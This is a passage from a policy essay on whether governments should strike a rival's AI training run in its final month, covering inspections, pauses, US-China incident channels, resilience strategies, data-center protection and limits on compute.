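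A rival that planned to finish in 30 days could announce 60, so the government needs a way to check. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to verify where advanced chips are and to allow AI-assisted inspections of data centers. If a run had 30 days left, inspectors would have to find out how much of the computation was done and confirm that no other site was working on the same model and that no useful checkpoint had already left the site.

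Recorded network traffic could help with some of this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method in which the inspecting side records a short code and a time for all data entering or leaving a data center. The operator must later show that its declared work matches those records. The volume of traffic would also show whether a 24-terabyte checkpoint could have been sent out over the network, though someone could carry it out on one or two large hard drives. The records would not cover the 60 days before the recorder was installed, and the method does not search for undeclared computers.

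Visits by inspectors need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as ready to use now, but notes that they are labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An inspector who came once a month could miss all of the last 30 days. The survey also cites a judgment by Miles Brundage and colleagues that the most demanding audits, meant to catch active deception, are not yet feasible.

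The racer that most needs monitoring also has the most reason to refuse it. Daley notes that a leader who expects a lasting advantage from finishing first would not want to warn its rivals. He also cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses. An inspector who knew the end date and the layout of the cooling plant would know much of what an attacker needs. Daley replies that both sides may still value warning if neither is sure that a small lead would last, because surprises are expensive to respond to.

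Declarations could also help by clearing harmless projects. Suppose that 5 percent of large runs are dangerous, and that developers declare 90 percent of the harmless ones and 20 percent of the dangerous ones. A declared run then has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with about 30 percent for an undeclared one. The government would have far fewer runs to worry about, but it would be more suspicious of the rest.

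An agreed pause would postpone the deadline. Both governments would stop any run that reached a set threshold, such as an amount of compute or a score on a test of dangerous abilities, until they agreed that it could continue. Inspectors can check idle chips more easily than busy ones. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that when inspectors cannot be sure what chips are doing, they power them down, keep verifying that the chips stay off, and, as a last resort, shut the whole site.

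The pause is not much use unless it comes early. If the rival broke it, inspectors took three days to notice, and a strike again took 21 days to prepare, the rival could train for 24 days before the strike was ready.

| Work left when the pause begins | Time to decide if the rival restarts with the same chips | Time to decide if it restarts with twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 66 days | 21 days |
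| 60 days | 36 days | 6 days |
| 30 days | 6 days | None (the run ends 9 days before a strike is ready) |

A pause with 30 days to go therefore protects the other side only if the rival also agrees not to add chips. Pauses also cost companies money, and a company that paused alone would lose customers to its competitors. Some people in the industry want governments to solve this problem, and in 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter asking governments to "pace" the development of leading models. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* responds that the risks are uncertain but governments should prepare now, partly because a public backlash could otherwise produce crude measures such as broad bans on new data centers.

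The United States and China have agreed on more modest measures. After Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held talks in September 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for the countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Within a week, they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

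A channel for incidents would let the government ask on the first of its eight days what the rival was doing. It would also let the rival report a failed cooling plant before its own generals mistook the failure for sabotage. The channel would not tell anyone when a run will end, and either side could lie. Lim and Kok describe deep mistrust, including American accusations that China steals AI. Still, a channel can be ready within a month, unlike most of the other proposals.

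### Making it safer to miss the deadline

The government in the test case leans toward attacking because it expects a loss of 100 if the rival completes a dangerous model. A modest reduction in that loss, to below about 83, would make never striking the better choice, but a government certain of the danger would hold back only if the loss were below 50.

In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller of RAND proposed a strategy for the United States called AGI Rideout. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' military uses of AI, so that it could avoid disaster however the technology develops. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. It draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A government that expects to survive the arrival of a rival's model has less reason to attack beforehand.

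A government can't easily prepare for weapons that nobody has invented, especially if the rival's AI can invent them quickly, but well-hidden submarines, duplicate command posts and secure software would help against many kinds of attack. These defenses take years to build, so in the last 30 days of a run the government has to rely on what it has already built. Defenses can also alarm the other side. A missile shield that protects a country from its rival's new weapons also protects it from retaliation, so the rival may see it as part of a bid for dominance.

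Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign projects closely, invest enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, protect its infrastructure and society, and keep the ability to retaliate. If the government in the test case had followed this advice, it would have models nearly as good as its rival's and would lose much less by letting the run finish.

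Mazarr accepts that promises alone won't work because there is too little trust. A promise not to attack is also least reliable when a government thinks it has eight days to save itself, and a state planning a dash would benefit from receiving one. He answers that AI will probably advance by many small steps, so such moments should be rare, and that the other parts of the strategy would absorb the shock if one came. The strategy is therefore weakest against the sudden breakthrough that motivates MAIM. Staying close to the leader also keeps both countries racing.

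The racer could also promise not to use the finished model to threaten its rivals' survival. Patell and Guest give two reasons to doubt such a promise: the power shift problem (today's penalties may later look trivial) and the type shift problem (the country's leaders or their aims may change).

Their model shows why ordinary signals fail. Suppose an aggressive government values domination at 100 and would lose 20 in reputation by breaking its promise. It would still gain 80 by breaking it. The promise restrains the government only if the penalty is at least as large as the prize. Spending 20 in advance to show good faith works no better, because the money is gone whether or not the government keeps its word. An aggressive government would spend 20 to avoid an attack now and take the 100 later, so its rivals learn nothing from the spending.

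Patell and Guest see more promise in having a country put at risk something valuable that it keeps only if it behaves well. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked its rivals, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The potential loss might be too small to deter an attack, and a country with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force, though it would have to attack the host and its rival at the same time. More speculative ideas include weapons that work only after an enemy has attacked, and a switch that cuts the power to important military data centers if their owner strikes first. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such constraints today.

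The United States could adopt some weaker measures now. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, although anyone who holds the weights can easily undo such training. Appointing officials with a record of restraint might help a little. Patell and Guest warn that some of these steps could backfire by suggesting that the United States expects new weapons soon.

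None of this would fully reassure a rival that was certain of an attack, but most rivals would be less sure. In the test case, if the government came to believe there was a one-in-five chance that the racer would keep its word after finishing a dangerous model, the government's expected loss from such a model would fall from 100 to 80, just enough to make never striking the better choice. Patell and Guest add that a promise may only have to last until the others catch up. With 30 days to go, the racer could offer little beyond statements and talks, which prove little because it could offer them just as easily in bad faith, so the more convincing measures have to be in place before the crisis.

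### Protecting sites or leaving them exposed

Burdette and Demelash recommend making attacks less effective. In a passage that Clark quotes, they suggest investing in "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" if the path to AGI depends on very large sites. The protection would not have to be perfect, because the government in the test case would stop preferring an attack if the attack's chance of success fell from 60 percent to below 50.

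No country could build all this in 30 days, and one that began in the final month would give its rival a reason to hurry. Dispersal can also put more places in danger. Balents (2026) reports in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* that after the strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf, Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of dozens of facilities belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies. She argues that data centers no longer count as neutral commercial infrastructure. A government that spread a secret project across ordinary cloud sites would expose the sites' other customers to attack.

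Hendrycks and Khoja give nearly the opposite advice. They want rival projects to remain "visible and vulnerable" to each other, and warn that a secretive and heavily protected race would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation. They argue that if a racer protects its sites anyway, it has to spend money and effort it could have put into research, so the threat of attack slows it down even if nobody attacks.

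The disagreement depends mostly on how many more governments would attempt a dash if their sites were safe. Suppose rivals attack 40 percent of dashes when sites are exposed, and 60 percent of those attacks succeed. When sites are protected, rivals attack only 10 percent, and 30 percent of those attacks succeed. These invented figures show how much the answer can change.

| Condition of the sites | Chance of a dash | Chance of an attack | Chance that someone completes a dangerous model |
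|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 5% | 2% | 3.8% |
| Protected, with no more dashes than before | 5% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Protected, with three times as many dashes | 15% | 1.5% | 14.6% |

If protecting the sites does not encourage dashes, it prevents three quarters of the attacks and makes a dangerous model only slightly more likely. If it triples the number of dashes, it prevents only a quarter of the attacks and makes a dangerous model almost four times as likely. In that case, protecting the sites would be right only for someone who thought an attack was more than 20 times as bad as a dangerous model.

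The MAIM paper's advice therefore makes sense if many governments would dash for a monopoly but are held back by fear of sabotage. The case for protection is stronger if few governments want a monopoly or if, as Mazarr expects, no single dash can win one. It is also stronger if Burdette and Demelash are right that a state with a monopoly is more likely to attack than one trying to prevent a monopoly. The exposed sites would then belong to the countries that are behind, and protecting them would prevent an attack without helping anyone toward dominance. Few officials in Washington would welcome protecting those sites if they included data centers in China.

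When a training run has 30 days left, exposure has already lost much of its power to restrain the developer racing to finish it. The case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore has to rest on exposure preventing such races from starting, and it is unknown whether it has prevented any.

Protection against theft is easier to combine with MAIM, because it need not make a training site harder to bomb. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites that run finished models, keep the parts of the system strictly separate, and use links that carry data only one way. RAND thinks companies could build them today with proven technology. But a rival that had expected to steal the model would lose an alternative to attacking, which is the dilemma Katzke and Futerman described.

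### Reversible steps and limits on the finished model

With eight days to decide, a government may want a step it can undo. It could offer to stand down its forces if the rival switched off its chips, and each side could reverse its part if the other cheated. The rival could comply the same day, and infrared satellite images would show the site cooling, but not whether the work had moved elsewhere.

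The rival might use the pause to send its checkpoint elsewhere. Sending a two-terabyte file within 30 days takes only about 6 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections. Inspectors would have to hold outgoing traffic below that rate and search everyone leaving the site for hard drives. If the developer already keeps copies off site, these precautions come too late, and the pause provides only time to negotiate. That could still be worthwhile, because the government loses little if the chips stay off and its forces stay ready to resume preparations.

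Limits on running models would still apply after training ended. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty under which inspectors would continuously check how registered clusters use their chips. They could restrict the speed of the links between chips so that a cluster could run models but not carry out a large training run. Countries that joined could keep using their chips as long as the checks worked.

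Agreeing to such limits could achieve part of what a strike after completion would. In the earlier example, a weapons project ran 5,000 copies of a model on 100,000 chips for 180 days. Under a limit of 10,000 chips, the project could run only 500 copies and would take 1,800 days, or nearly five years. A government that trusted the limit could let the deadline pass with less fear.

A limit on compute would not prevent small uses, such as planning one cyberattack, and it would have to fall as fast as engineers cut the compute that a task needs. Slow links between chips would not stop all training either, because separate groups of chips can share much of the reinforcement learning. The limits make more sense against an intelligence explosion, which needs a great many chips.

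They also depend on knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track new ones, because few companies can make them. Three firms produce the fast memory that leading AI chips use, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. The weak point is hidden sites full of older chips. Inspectors could still monitor known chips if the limit falls, because they check each chip separately.

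Koopmanschap and Barten do not discuss what should happen if inspectors find a violation. MIRI notes that its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called in 2023 for a moratorium whose members would be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Under a treaty that relied on this threat, a government could still have to decide whether to strike before a run was complete. If a member expelled the inspectors with 30 days of work left, the others would have the same eight days to decide. The expulsion would be better evidence than a satellite photograph, though, because developers of harmless models would have little reason to expel inspectors they had already accepted.
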